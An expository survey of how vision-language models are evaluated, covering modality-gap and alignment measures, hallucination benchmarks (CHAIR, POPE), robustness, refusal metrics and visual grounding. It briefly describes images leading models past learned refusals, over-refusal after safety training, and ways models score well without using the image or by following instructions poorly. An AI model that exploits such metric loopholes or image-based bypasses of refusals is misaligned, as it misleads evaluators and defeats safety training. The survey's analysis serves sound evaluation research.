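# Alignment Metrics and Robustness in Vision-Language Models

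## Vision-language models, the two senses of alignment, and the outcomes measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes both images and text as input. Some VLMs find or sort pictures by matching them against captions, and others answer questions about a picture in full sentences. A computer receives a photograph as a grid of pixel values and a sentence as a string of word fragments, and nothing in the raw data connects the two. Developers therefore train both kinds of VLM to turn images and texts into lists of numbers, called representations or embeddings, which should correspond when an image and a text have the same content.

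Researchers can score that correspondence, but does a model behave better when its image and text representations fit together better? Its answers might survive small changes to the input. It might also invent fewer objects, refuse harmful requests more reliably, or admit when a picture does not support an answer. There is some reason to doubt this even before testing it. *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys many cases in which VLMs relied on the text, made little use of the picture and still performed competitively.

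### How the two main kinds of model work

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes an example from its training data in which people try to fit their luggage into a black sport utility vehicle in an underground car park. The accompanying question is "What type of vehicle is featured in the image?"

A dual-encoder model has one network for images and another for texts, and both put out vectors in the same space. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Their method is contrastive training. Take a batch of N pairs and compute the cosine similarity s<sub>ij</sub> between every image i and every text j, which gives an N × N grid with the true pairs on the diagonal. Then minimise

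L = −(1/2N) Σ<sub>i</sub> [ log( e^(s<sub>ii</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> e^(s<sub>ij</sub>/τ) ) + log( e^(s<sub>ii</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> e^(s<sub>ji</sub>/τ) ) ]

The first term is small when each image gives most of its probability to its own caption, and the second when each caption gives most of its probability to its own image. The temperature τ, which the model also learns, sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch held about 1.07 billion wrong pairings. The loss depends on how much closer a true caption is to its image than the other captions are, not on its absolute distance. Images and texts can therefore occupy separate regions of the space, a separation called the modality gap.

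CLIP cannot answer the question about the vehicle directly. Someone first has to turn it into candidate captions, such as "a photo of a sport utility vehicle", "a photo of a bus" and "a photo of a motorcycle". The model encodes the photograph and the three captions, and its answer is the caption most similar to the photograph. Suppose the similarities are 0.27, 0.25 and 0.22 (invented numbers). When they are multiplied by 100, the largest factor that Radford and colleagues allowed, the captions get probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 1%, so a difference of 0.02 in similarity is enough to make the answer look confident.

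A generative VLM, such as Liu and colleagues' LLaVA, writes its answer. LLaVA combines CLIP's image encoder, a language model called Vicuna, and a projector that connects them. The encoder turns the photograph into a set of feature vectors. The projector, which was a single matrix in the first version, converts these into visual tokens, vectors of the same size as the ones Vicuna uses for words. Vicuna takes the visual tokens and the question and generates the answer one token at a time, conditioning each on the image, the question and the words so far. For the car park, the answer begins "The image features a black sport utility vehicle (SUV)".

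Training runs in two stages. In the first, Liu and colleagues froze the image encoder and the language model and trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, until Vicuna could produce the caption from the visual tokens. In the second, instruction tuning, they trained the projector and the language model on 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning about images. Some later developers also update the image encoder at this stage, but *Analyzing Fine-Grained Alignment and Enhancing Vision Understanding in Multimodal Language Models* (2025) still describes LLaVA's two stages as the standard procedure.

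A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the instruction examples for the second stage. It worked from captions and object coordinates, without the photographs, but its prompt told it to answer as if it could see the image. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, suspect that models pick up invented details from synthetic instructions of this sort.

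The two designs also fail in different ways. A dual encoder has to use the image, since its only output is the similarity between an image vector and a text vector. A generative VLM can produce a fluent answer without using the image, by relying on the question and its own earlier words. For example, "a black SUV" is a plausible guess for a question about a vehicle.

### Two senses of alignment

Liu and colleagues call their first training stage "pre-training for feature alignment". The stage serves representational alignment, which is how well a model's internal representations of images and of text correspond. Safety alignment is training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The first stage does not address safety alignment, and its design includes no harmful requests.

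Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) use both senses of alignment in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*. They distinguish aligning image embeddings with the language model's input space from improving the model's safety alignment, and propose a link between the two. A language model learns from text to refuse harmful requests. Once an image encoder is attached, even a blank or irrelevant picture can lead to a harmful answer to a prompt that the language model alone would refuse. If this happens because visual tokens lie far from the word tokens on which the refusals were learned, then moving the visual tokens closer should restore the refusals.

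The idea that aligning image and text representations more closely makes a VLM safer is reasonable, but it is only a hypothesis. A language model with no safety training and a perfect projector would comply with a harmful request in an image as readily as with the same request in text. A VLM that refuses every prompt with an image attached would never comply with a harmful request that includes one, however well or poorly its representations are aligned. Using "alignment" for both safety and representational similarity hides this distinction. The argument "poorly aligned models are dangerous, this method improves alignment, so this method makes models safer" fails because its first premise is about refusals and its second is about distances between vectors.

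A third usage adds to the confusion. In *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) discuss both representational alignment and "behavioral alignment", by which they mean accurate and consistent answers about images, not refusal of harmful requests. They class POPE and CHAIR, the two tests for invented objects described below, as measures of alignment, so a developer could truthfully report better alignment without anyone having examined the model's representations.

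Shu and colleagues also hold that strong representational alignment "typically supports" good behaviour, and that poor representational alignment sets an upper limit on what a model can do. The second claim is weaker than it sounds, because models with the same limit can perform very differently, and raising the limit does not by itself improve any of them. The first claim is the one that needs evidence, and some kinds of evidence are stronger than others. A correlation across models can show that better alignment scores go along with better behaviour in the models compared, but those models usually also differ in their data, size and language model. An intervention changes how one model is trained or run and holds the rest fixed, so it can show that the change altered behaviour. A paired test gives one model the same request in two forms, so it can show that the model's behaviour depends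 on the form.

### Object hallucination

Object hallucination occurs when a model mentions an object that is not in the image, or says that it is there when asked. Researchers measure it by checking the captions a model writes or by asking it yes/no questions.

The caption check is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It has two versions:

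CHAIR<sub>i</sub> = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR<sub>s</sub> = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

Rohrbach and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a woman on the phone. One captioning model wrote that she was talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. The caption mentions a person, a cell phone and a bench, so CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 1/3 and CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is 1. A second model wrote only that a woman was talking on a cell phone, and scored 0 on both. For a test set of these two captions, CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 1/5 and CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is 1/2. CIDEr, a standard score for similarity to human captions, was higher for the caption with the bench (0.87) than for the accurate one (0.54).

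Rohrbach and colleagues decided which objects were in each picture by combining the object labels of MSCOCO, a public collection of photographs annotated for 80 kinds of object, with captions that people had written for the same photographs. They used a list of synonyms to map words such as "player" to "person". Their method does not count invented objects outside the 80 kinds.

CHAIR's larger weakness is that its scores depend on how much the model writes. Li and colleagues asked five VLMs for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description", which is nearly the same request. With the second prompt, MiniGPT-4's captions became almost five times as long and its CHAIR<sub>s</sub> rose from 9.5% to 31.5%. LLaVA's CHAIR<sub>s</sub> rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses the metric, with a prompt for a detailed description and a 512-token limit. Two CHAIR scores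 are comparable only if the prompt and the token limit match.

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a more stable alternative. They took 500 MSCOCO images and wrote six questions for each, all of the form "Is there a car in the image?" Three questions name objects that are present and three name objects that are absent. The absent objects are drawn at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often occur together with those in the picture. The last method is called "adversarial", although it does not alter the image. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still uses all three methods.

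Go back to the car park. The annotations list a person, a backpack and a suitcase; suppose there is no dog, umbrella or train. A model that says yes to everything gets three questions right and three wrong. Over the full set of 3,000 questions it has 1,500 true positives, 1,500 false positives and no negatives of either sort. Then:

- accuracy = 1,500 / 3,000 = 50%
- precision = 1,500 / 3,000 = 50%
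- recall = 1,500 / 1,500 = 100%
- F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 66.7%

POPE's main score is F1, and a model that answers yes to every question gets an F1 of 66.7% without using the image. A model that always answers no has the same accuracy, 50%, but an F1 of zero, so F1 penalizes a bias towards no much more than a bias towards yes. MultiModal-GPT said yes to every question in the popular and adversarial versions, which gave it 50% accuracy and an F1 of 66.7% on both. LLaVA answered yes to 99.1% of the questions in the adversarial version and got an F1 of 66.98%. Li and colleagues therefore report the share of yes answers alongside F1, and a POPE result is hard to interpret without it.

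POPE's labels are also not accurate enough to separate newer models. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-label the 500 images. Among questions with the official answer "yes", 9.3% of the labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous; among the "no" questions, the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. The 17 models they tested had average F1 scores between 85.7% and 90.1%. After the corrections, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth. A one-point gain on POPE is therefore weak evidence that a training method has improved a model.

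### Robustness

A model is robust if its output stays correct, or at least stays the same, when something about the input changes. Calling a model robust means little without specifying that change.

Embedding noise is the most abstract case, in which the experimenter leaves the image and text unchanged and adds random numbers to their vectors. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) defines robustness as the probability that an item's nearest neighbour in the other modality stays the same when noise is added to that modality's embeddings. In the car park example, the model is robust if the SUV caption is still nearest to the photograph after noise has slightly shifted all three caption embeddings. The definition ignores correctness, so a model that classifies the SUV as a bus both before and after the noise is added also counts as robust.

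Rephrasing changes the words of a prompt but keeps its meaning. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet images rose by 1.3% when Radford and colleagues replaced bare class names with "A photo of a" followed by the name. For generative models, Li and colleagues tried four wordings each of the POPE question and the CHAIR prompt on LLaVA. The POPE F1 scores averaged 67.43 with a standard deviation of 0.78, and the CHAIR<sub>i</sub> scores averaged 13.88 with a standard deviation of 3.22. They conclude that POPE is the more stable test. It may be, but the LLaVA results are weak evidence for this, because LLaVA answers yes about 95% of the time or more, and a model that does so will give stable answers to almost any wording.

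Image corruption is unintended damage such as blur, sensor noise or heavy compression. An adversarial change is a deliberate alteration, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker has searched for to make the model fail. Good results on corrupted images are therefore weak evidence of robustness to attacks, because random damage is rarely the worst case.

A dataset shift replaces the whole collection of inputs. Radford and colleagues test CLIP on datasets it was never trained for, mainly to see how well it takes on new tasks. They treat results on generic image collections such as CIFAR-10, which match no clear real-world task, more as a measure of robustness to dataset shift. Rohrbach and colleagues tested captioning models under a sharper shift, in which object pairs that appear together in the test captions never appear together in the training captions. The share of captions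 that mention an object not in the image rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 21.3% for another. It fell from 7.4% to 6.2% for a third model, but that model's object detector had seen the test images during training.

### Refusal and declining

A VLM can fail to answer for two quite different reasons. It refuses when the request is harmful, and it declines when the image does not support an answer. Each has an error on either side:

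| Measure | What it is the share of | A model that scores a perfect zero |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate | Harmful requests that get a harmful response | Refuses everything |
| Over-refusal rate | Harmless requests that get a refusal | Complies with everything |
| Mirage rate | Questions with a missing, blank or wrong image that get an answer as if the image supported them | Declines everything |
| False abstention rate | Questions with a valid image that get a statement that it supports no answer | Never declines |

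None of the four outcomes is very informative without the one it is paired with. Yang and colleagues identify over-refusal as a persistent drawback of training on safety data, so if a paper reports only a lower unsafe rate, readers can't tell whether the model has become safer or just refuses more often.

For N harmful prompts with responses y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>N</sub>, Yang and colleagues compute the unsafe rate as (1/N) Σ 1{J(y<sub>i</sub>) = True}, where the judge J is a second model, Beaver-dam-7B, that marks each response as harmful or not. A low unsafe rate does not necessarily mean a high refusal rate. The judge may well mark a rambling reply that misses the point of a harmful request as harmless, even though it is not a refusal, so a model can lower its unsafe rate by getting worse at following instructions.

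The mirage rate is a newer metric. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without providing the images. They counted a mirage whenever a model described the missing image without expressing doubt, which leading models did more than 60% of the time on average. They distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model adds a false detail to an image it was given. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) also tests models with black images and with real images that belong to other questions. It does not count a mirage when a model accurately describes the wrong image, even if the model never mentions that the image is wrong. Mirage rates from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

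Refusing and declining are easy to confuse in practice. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro for diagnoses from medical images that did not exist, they grouped three kinds of reply under "No diagnosis found": replies that noted the missing image, refusals to diagnose on safety grounds, and empty replies. Only the first kind shows that the model detected that the image was missing. A model trained to be cautious about medical advice could score well on such a count and still describe a missing X-ray when the question sounded harmless.

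## Measures of image-text representational alignment

Representational alignment concerns the vectors inside a model, unlike refusals or invented objects, which anyone can count by reading the model's answers. Researchers score this alignment with several measures, which can give conflicting results for the same model.

The measures differ most in whether they use the pairing of images and captions. The mean modality gap and the Modality Integration Rate (MIR) measure the distance between the set of image embeddings and the set of text embeddings, so shuffling the captions among the images would not change either measure. Pair similarity, retrieval accuracy and neighbour overlap depend on which caption belongs to which image.

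Take photographs of a dog, a cat and a truck, each with a correct caption, and suppose that a dual-encoder model gives them these embeddings (invented numbers, and every vector has length 1):

| | Image | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.8, 0, −0.6) |
| Cat | (0.4, 0.69, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.69, −0.6) |
| Truck | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0, −0.6) |

The first two coordinates carry the content, and they agree exactly within each pair. The third coordinate only separates images from captions.

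### Distances between two clouds of points

The usual measure of the modality gap comes from Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*. It is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

gap = ‖ (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub> − (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> y<sub>i</sub> ‖

In the example the averages differ only in the third coordinate, so the gap is 0.6 − (−0.6) = 1.2. For CLIP, Liang and colleagues found a gap of 0.82 on 5,000 MSCOCO pairs. The gap can be at most 2 for vectors of length 1.

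The distance between the means of two sets of embeddings can be close to zero even when the sets do not overlap. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, trained two image encoders on pairs of identical images until the contrastive loss reached zero. The mean embeddings ended up only 0.06 apart, but a linear classifier could still tell with 100% accuracy which encoder an embedding came from.

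A small modality gap also does not show that the right items match, as *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) points out. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) reports that fine-tuning CLIP on MSCOCO at a very high temperature reduced the gap to 0.02, but the correct caption came first for only 50% of images. Ordinary fine-tuning left a gap of 0.88 and put the correct caption first for 76%.

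*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann et al., 2024) adds that the mean gap ignores how much of the space a model uses, which makes it hard to compare across models. The paper's Relative Modality Gap is roughly M / (M + W), where M is the average distance within matched pairs and W is the average distance between items of the same modality. Shuffling the captions changes this measure but not the mean gap.

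For generative VLMs, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate*, proposed MIR. It compares visual tokens and text tokens inside the language model, where lower means closer:

1. Run images and texts through the model and collect both sets of tokens after each layer k.
2. Multiply both sets by the factor that gives the layer's text tokens an average length of 1. Tokens get longer in deeper layers, and without this step the later layers would look further apart than they are.
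3. Drop tokens of extreme length, using a cut-off of three standard deviations.
4. Compute the Fréchet distance between the two sets, which compares their means μ and their covariances Σ:

D<sub>k</sub> = ‖μ<sub>v</sub> − μ<sub>t</sub>‖² + Tr( Σ<sub>v</sub> + Σ<sub>t</sub> − 2(Σ<sub>v</sub>Σ<sub>t</sub>)<sup>1/2</sup> )

5. Add up the layers and take the logarithm: MIR = log Σ<sub>k</sub> D<sub>k</sub>.

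Suppose that each token is a single number. If a layer's visual tokens have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and its text tokens have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, then D = (3 − 1)² + (2 − 1)² = 5. If a second layer has D = 1, MIR is ln(5 + 1) ≈ 1.79. Reducing the second layer's D to 0 would lower MIR only to 1.61, while halving the first layer's D would lower it to 1.25. Huang and colleagues found that in real models, too, the first few layers have the widest gaps and dominate the score, so MIR is a poor guide to what happens deeper in the model.

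MIR also hardly depends on what the images and text are about. Huang and colleagues computed it for LLaVA-1.5 on 100 MSCOCO images, once with the images' own captions and once with unrelated news text of the same length, and got similar scores. They use news text by default. They consider this insensitivity to content a strength, and it is convenient for monitoring training, since about 20 samples are enough for a stable value. But a model could have a low MIR even if its visual tokens for a dog lay closer to the word "truck" than to the word "dog".

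### Scores that depend on the pairing

The simplest score of this sort is the cosine similarity of an image and its caption, averaged over pairs. In the example it is 0.8² − 0.6² = 0.28 for the dog, and the same for the other two. *CLIPScore* (2021) uses CLIP's similarity to grade captions without comparing them with human ones:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine similarity, 0)

Each of the three captions would score 0.70. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) notes that the maximum score is 2.5.

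Pairs whose content agrees perfectly have a similarity of only 0.28 because the gap lowers every similarity. The dog photograph scores −0.04 with the cat caption and −1 with the truck caption. Absolute similarities from two models are therefore comparable only if their gaps are alike. CLIP's errors also affect CLIPScore. Schrodi and colleagues found that in most contrastive models, objects affect similarity more than attributes such as colour do, so naming the right object in the wrong colour probably lowers a caption's score too little.

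Retrieval accuracy avoids the problem of scale by using only ranks. Recall@K is the share of images whose own caption is among the K most similar candidates. In the example, each photograph's own caption ranks first, so recall@1 is 100% despite the large gap. However, the score depends on the set of candidates. A random guess is right a third of the time with three candidates and 0.1% of the time with 1,000, and retrieving another photograph's caption counts as an error even if it fits equally well. Large values of K also hide differences between models. For the two fine-tuned models from Mager and colleagues, recall@1 was 76% and 50%, but recall@10 was 99% and 93%.

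Researchers can also compare an image encoder with a language model that has never been trained on images. The two have no common space, so there is no distance between an image and its caption. Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap gets around this by asking whether the items that are neighbours among the images are also neighbours among the captions. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) gives the formula as

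S = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> |N<sub>k</sub><sup>X</sup>(i) ∩ N<sub>k</sub><sup>Y</sup>(i)| / k

where N<sub>k</sub><sup>X</sup>(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of item i in space X. If k is 5 and an item has two neighbours in common, it scores 2/5 = 0.4. Chance would give 5/999, or about 0.005, among 1,000 items.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which argues that models trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world alike, reports a top score of only 0.16, using k = 10 and about 1,000 items. That is some 16 times the chance level but still far from 1, and the paper leaves open whether it reflects strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment. The score also depends a good deal on k and the number of items, n. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) shows that it approaches 1 as k approaches n, whatever the models, and finds that the reported tendency of alignment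 to rise with language ability weakens in larger collections.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) stresses that neighbour overlap ignores distances. It also ignores position. Reversing the sign of the first two coordinates of every caption in the example preserves the distances between captions, so the overlap stays at 1, but no photograph is now closest to its own caption and recall@1 falls to zero. A high overlap is therefore not evidence that a model can match pictures to text.

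Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is also usable on two separate spaces, and it takes account of how strongly items resemble each other. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, defines it as

CKA(u, v) = ‖Cov(u, v)‖² / ( ‖Cov(u)‖ ‖Cov(v)‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1. Its weakness is that the few directions in which the embeddings vary most can dominate it, so CKA and neighbour overlap sometimes rank models differently.

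Now give the dog photograph the cat's caption, the cat photograph the truck's and the truck photograph the dog's. The embeddings stay as they were:

| Measure | Correct captions | Shuffled captions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Fréchet distance (as in one layer of MIR) | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Average pair similarity | 0.28 | −0.57 |
| Average CLIPScore | 0.70 | 0 |
| Recall@1 | 100% | 0% |
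| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.54 |

Overlap and CKA stay well above zero only because the number of items is so small. In a working VLM, shuffling could also change MIR slightly, since text tokens can attend to the image tokens before them. The comparison with news text suggests that this effect is small.

### Why the modality gap arises

Contrastive training rewards a model for bringing matched images and texts together, yet the two end up apart. Researchers disagree about why and offer three main explanations.

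**Initialisation and contrastive training.** Liang and colleagues found that an untrained network maps its inputs into a narrow cone. In a randomly initialised ResNet, a common image network, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings is 0.99. Two encoders with different random weights have different cones, so there is a gap between image and text embeddings before training begins. When they trained CLIP from scratch with the usual initialisation, the gap went from 1.19 to 1.30. When they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, it went from 0.04 to 0.75. Initialisation therefore affects the size of the final gap, but training creates one even when there is almost none at the start.

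*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* explains why training may then fail to close the gap. If the two clouds start out tight and far apart, the first steps mostly shrink each cloud along the line between them. Eventually all images share one coordinate on that line and all captions share another, as in the third coordinate of the example. From then on, if the model's soft matching of images to captions is balanced in both directions, a caption's attraction to its own image and its repulsion from the images as a whole cancel along that line. Training continues to align the other coordinates, and the loss gets close to zero while the gap remains.

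Temperature also affects the gap. Mager and colleagues gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits, so there was no initial gap and only one modality. At a temperature of 0.01, about where CLIP's ends up, the means of the two sets of embeddings moved 0.75 apart and a classifier could separate the sets perfectly. At 0.09 the distance was 0.07, and at higher temperatures the classifier did no better than chance. They attribute the gap to ranking errors. When a wrong caption outranks the right one, the loss at low temperature is roughly the difference between the two similarities divided by the temperature. A model that cannot fix the ranking can still lower the loss by bringing all the similarities closer together, which places the captions in a tight cluster away from the image.

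A photograph contains far more than its caption mentions, and the image encoder cannot predict which details the caption includes. Schrodi and colleagues argue that this information imbalance limits how close matched pairs can get. Once a model reaches the limit, it can lower the loss further only by pushing mismatched images and texts apart, which separates the two modalities.

They tested this on synthetic images of digits that varied in thickness, colour, size and other attributes. They kept the images fixed and changed how many attributes the captions listed. The gap shrank as the captions became more complete, and with complete captions, training closed even a large initial gap. They also trained CLIP models on 12 million web images with full, half or quarter captions, and fuller captions again gave a smaller gap. Because only the captions changed, these results are good evidence that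 incomplete captions contribute to the gap.

Imbalance may explain most of the gap's size without being necessary for some separation. In Fahim and colleagues' experiment, the encoders still separated on identical images, which have no imbalance, but the means were only 0.06 apart, compared with 0.82 in CLIP.

**Low-dimensional embeddings.** In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) measure the modality gap as the angle between the mean directions of the image and text embeddings. They prove that as the contrastive loss reaches its minimum, this angle goes to zero if the embeddings can use the whole space or if each modality is confined to a cone. If the embeddings have collapsed onto two different hyperplanes, the angle goes to the smallest angle possible between those hyperplanes. They conclude that this collapse, rather than the cones,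 causes the gap.

*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* disputes this with a simulation in which both clouds start with equal variance in every dimension and a gap still remains after training. It concludes that dimensional collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for the gap. The two results are mathematically compatible. Yi and colleagues prove where the minimum lies, while the simulation shows that gradient descent can stop at a loss near zero without reaching it. The simulation is more relevant to real models, since nobody trains CLIP to the exact minimum of its loss.

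*One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) observes that studies of the gap's causes measure different things. Some measure the distance between the mean image and text embeddings, while others measure how separable the two sets of embeddings are. An explanation of one may not explain the other.

### How much of a score comes from the wording of captions

People mention different things when they describe the same photograph, and a language model gives each description a different embedding. Kutlu (November 2026) examined how much this affects alignment scores by comparing an image encoder, DINOv2-g, with 16 language models on 3,200 MSCOCO images with five captions each and 5,000 video clips with 20 captions each.

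Kutlu treats a caption's embedding as the sum of a part common to all captions of the scene and a part specific to that caption. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with one another and with the image side, then

raw CKA = CKA* × A<sub>image</sub> × A<sub>text</sub>

CKA* is the corrected alignment, which compares only the common parts. Each reliability factor A lies between 0 and 1 and equals ‖B‖ / ‖B + W/r‖, where B is the covariance of the common part, W is the covariance of the specific part, and r is the number of captions averaged. If B and W are both 1, a single caption has a reliability of 1/2, and the average of five has a reliability of 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Estimating B and W takes at least two captions per scene, because they can't be separated using only one.

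The reliability of a single caption ranged from 0.23 to 0.80 across the language models on MSCOCO and from 0.20 to 0.58 on the video clips, roughly a threefold spread in both. Two models that agree equally well with the images could therefore get raw scores that differ threefold only because one is more sensitive to wording.

This was enough to change rankings. MiniLM, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters, was trained to give similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings. On the video clips, its raw CKA was 0.268, against 0.171 for Pythia-6.9B, a language model about 300 times as large. After correction, Pythia scored higher, with 0.546 against MiniLM's 0.516. MiniLM's raw lead came from its consistency across captions. The problem also affects neighbour overlap. Averaging 20 captions instead of using one raised Pythia's overlap on the clips from 0.038 to 0.154.

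Kutlu tested the correction by using two captions per video clip to predict the alignment with 6, 12 and 18 captions averaged, and the average error was at most 0.004. A similar test on MSCOCO failed the standard set in advance because the uncertainty was too large. Kutlu attributes this to making the predictions on one half of the images and checking them on the other. The video result is cleaner because it used the same clips for both steps.

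The correction cannot recover what every caption leaves out. If no annotator mentions the wallpaper, the correction treats its absence as part of the scene. It also fails when reliability is close to zero: one early layer of a Pythia model had a raw CKA of 0.004 and a corrected value of 0.919, which Kutlu advises against interpreting. The study examined separately trained encoders, so the threefold spread may not hold for CLIP-like models. CLIP-like models probably face the same problem in some form, because a retrieval test with one caption per image also depends on what the annotator chose to mention.

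Kutlu recommends using at least two captions or other observations per scene and reporting reliability alongside alignment. To predict the gain from averaging, researchers should use the full covariance formula above. The Spearman–Brown correction from psychology, which uses a single reliability number, generally underestimates this gain. When researchers resample scenes to estimate uncertainty, they should give repeated scenes extra weight, because treating the copies as new scenes inflates the scores.

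The remaining recommendation is to give two language models different captions of the same scene when comparing them. On MSCOCO, the median raw CKA between language models was 0.574 when both received the same caption and 0.193 when they received different ones. Using 0.574 as the standard for image-text alignment makes images and text look further apart than they are, because an image encoder and a language model never receive the same input.

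## Measures of visual grounding

Researchers try to measure visual grounding, the extent to which a model's answer depends on what the image shows. The alignment scores above cannot show whether a model used the image to answer a particular question, because they describe how well images and texts correspond across a whole collection.

Suppose someone shows a VLM a photograph of a dog on a surfboard and asks whether the dog is wearing a collar. Different measures of visual grounding test whether the model can locate the dog, for example by drawing a box around it, whether it attends to the dog while it answers, or whether its answer would change if the photograph showed no collar or were missing.

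People use "grounding" to mean localisation, attention, or dependence on the image. Researchers usually study dependence by removing or replacing the image. Localisation and attention are only indirect evidence of dependence. For example, a model asked whether a dog is wearing a collar could draw a perfect box around the dog and still answer "no" because few captions about dogs mention collars.

### Locating an object

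The usual score for a box or region is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted region A and the true region B share, divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

VLMs divide an image into square patches. LLaVA-1.5 uses a 24 × 24 grid, or 576 patches, each of which becomes one visual token. Suppose the dog covers 58 patches and the model's predicted region also covers 58, but the two share only 29. Together they cover 58 + 58 − 29 = 87 patches, so the IoU is 29/87, or 0.33. The score is below a half even though half of the predicted region is correct, because IoU penalises both the patches the model missed and those it wrongly included. A common pass mark is 0.5, which two regions of this size reach only if they share at least 39 patches, about two-thirds of each.

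Pointing accuracy is more lenient. The model gives a single point, and the score is the share of points that land on the right object. A point on the dog's tail counts as much as one on its neck, which matters if the question is about a collar. The score also depends on object size. A random point would hit this dog about 10% of the time and an object that fills half the image 50% of the time.

Both scores require an object to compare the model's answer with. If the model is asked to find a dog in a photograph that has none, no box is correct. A test that includes only objects that are present therefore cannot detect a model that draws a box for every request.

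### Attention to the image

When a generative VLM produces a token, each attention head in each layer assigns weights to the available visual and textual tokens. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much each token contributes to the head's output. Attention mass is the total weight on the visual tokens. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) averages this total over the heads of a layer. *HALMES* (2026) uses a similar measure, the visual attention ratio, as one of its signals for detecting hallucination.

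Papers normalize attention to the image in different ways. For example, if a token puts 0.3 of its attention on the image, 0.5 on the text before the image and 0.2 on the text after it, its attention mass on the image is 0.3. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) leaves out the text before the image, which would give 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. *Contrast Where It Matters* (2026) compares a region's share of the visual attention with its share of the patches. If a dog covers 10% of the patches and receives 30% of the visual attention, it gets three times its proportional share.

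The text before the image is a problem because it often contains attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little meaning. Shukla and Kira (2026) explain in *SAGE* that a head's weights must add up to 1, so surplus attention has to go somewhere, and the first tokens are available at every step. Punctuation and words such as "and" can also act as sinks. Irrelevant image patches can too, so a high attention mass does not necessarily mean that the model is using the relevant part of the image.

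Shukla and Kira also report that 88.4% of hallucination errors occur within five tokens after a sink. Their list of sinks includes full stops, commas, "and" and "or", so much of any ordinary caption falls within five tokens of one. Without the corresponding figure for correct words, the 88.4% is weak evidence of a link between sinks and hallucination.

Other measures describe the shape of the attention. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, use two of them. Spatial entropy is

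H = −Σ<sub>s</sub> m<sub>s</sub> log m<sub>s</sub>

where m<sub>s</sub> is the share of the visual attention on patch s. It is 0 if one patch receives everything, 4.06 if 58 patches share the attention equally, and 6.36 if all 576 do. Entropy ignores position, so attention split equally between two patches scores 0.69 whether they are adjacent or in opposite corners. The cluster count fills this gap. Mann and colleagues keep the patches with the top 30% of the attention, group those that share an edge, and subtract one from the number of groups, so a single focus scores 0.

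Neither measure takes account of where the object is. Attention concentrated on the surfboard scores as well as attention concentrated on the collar.

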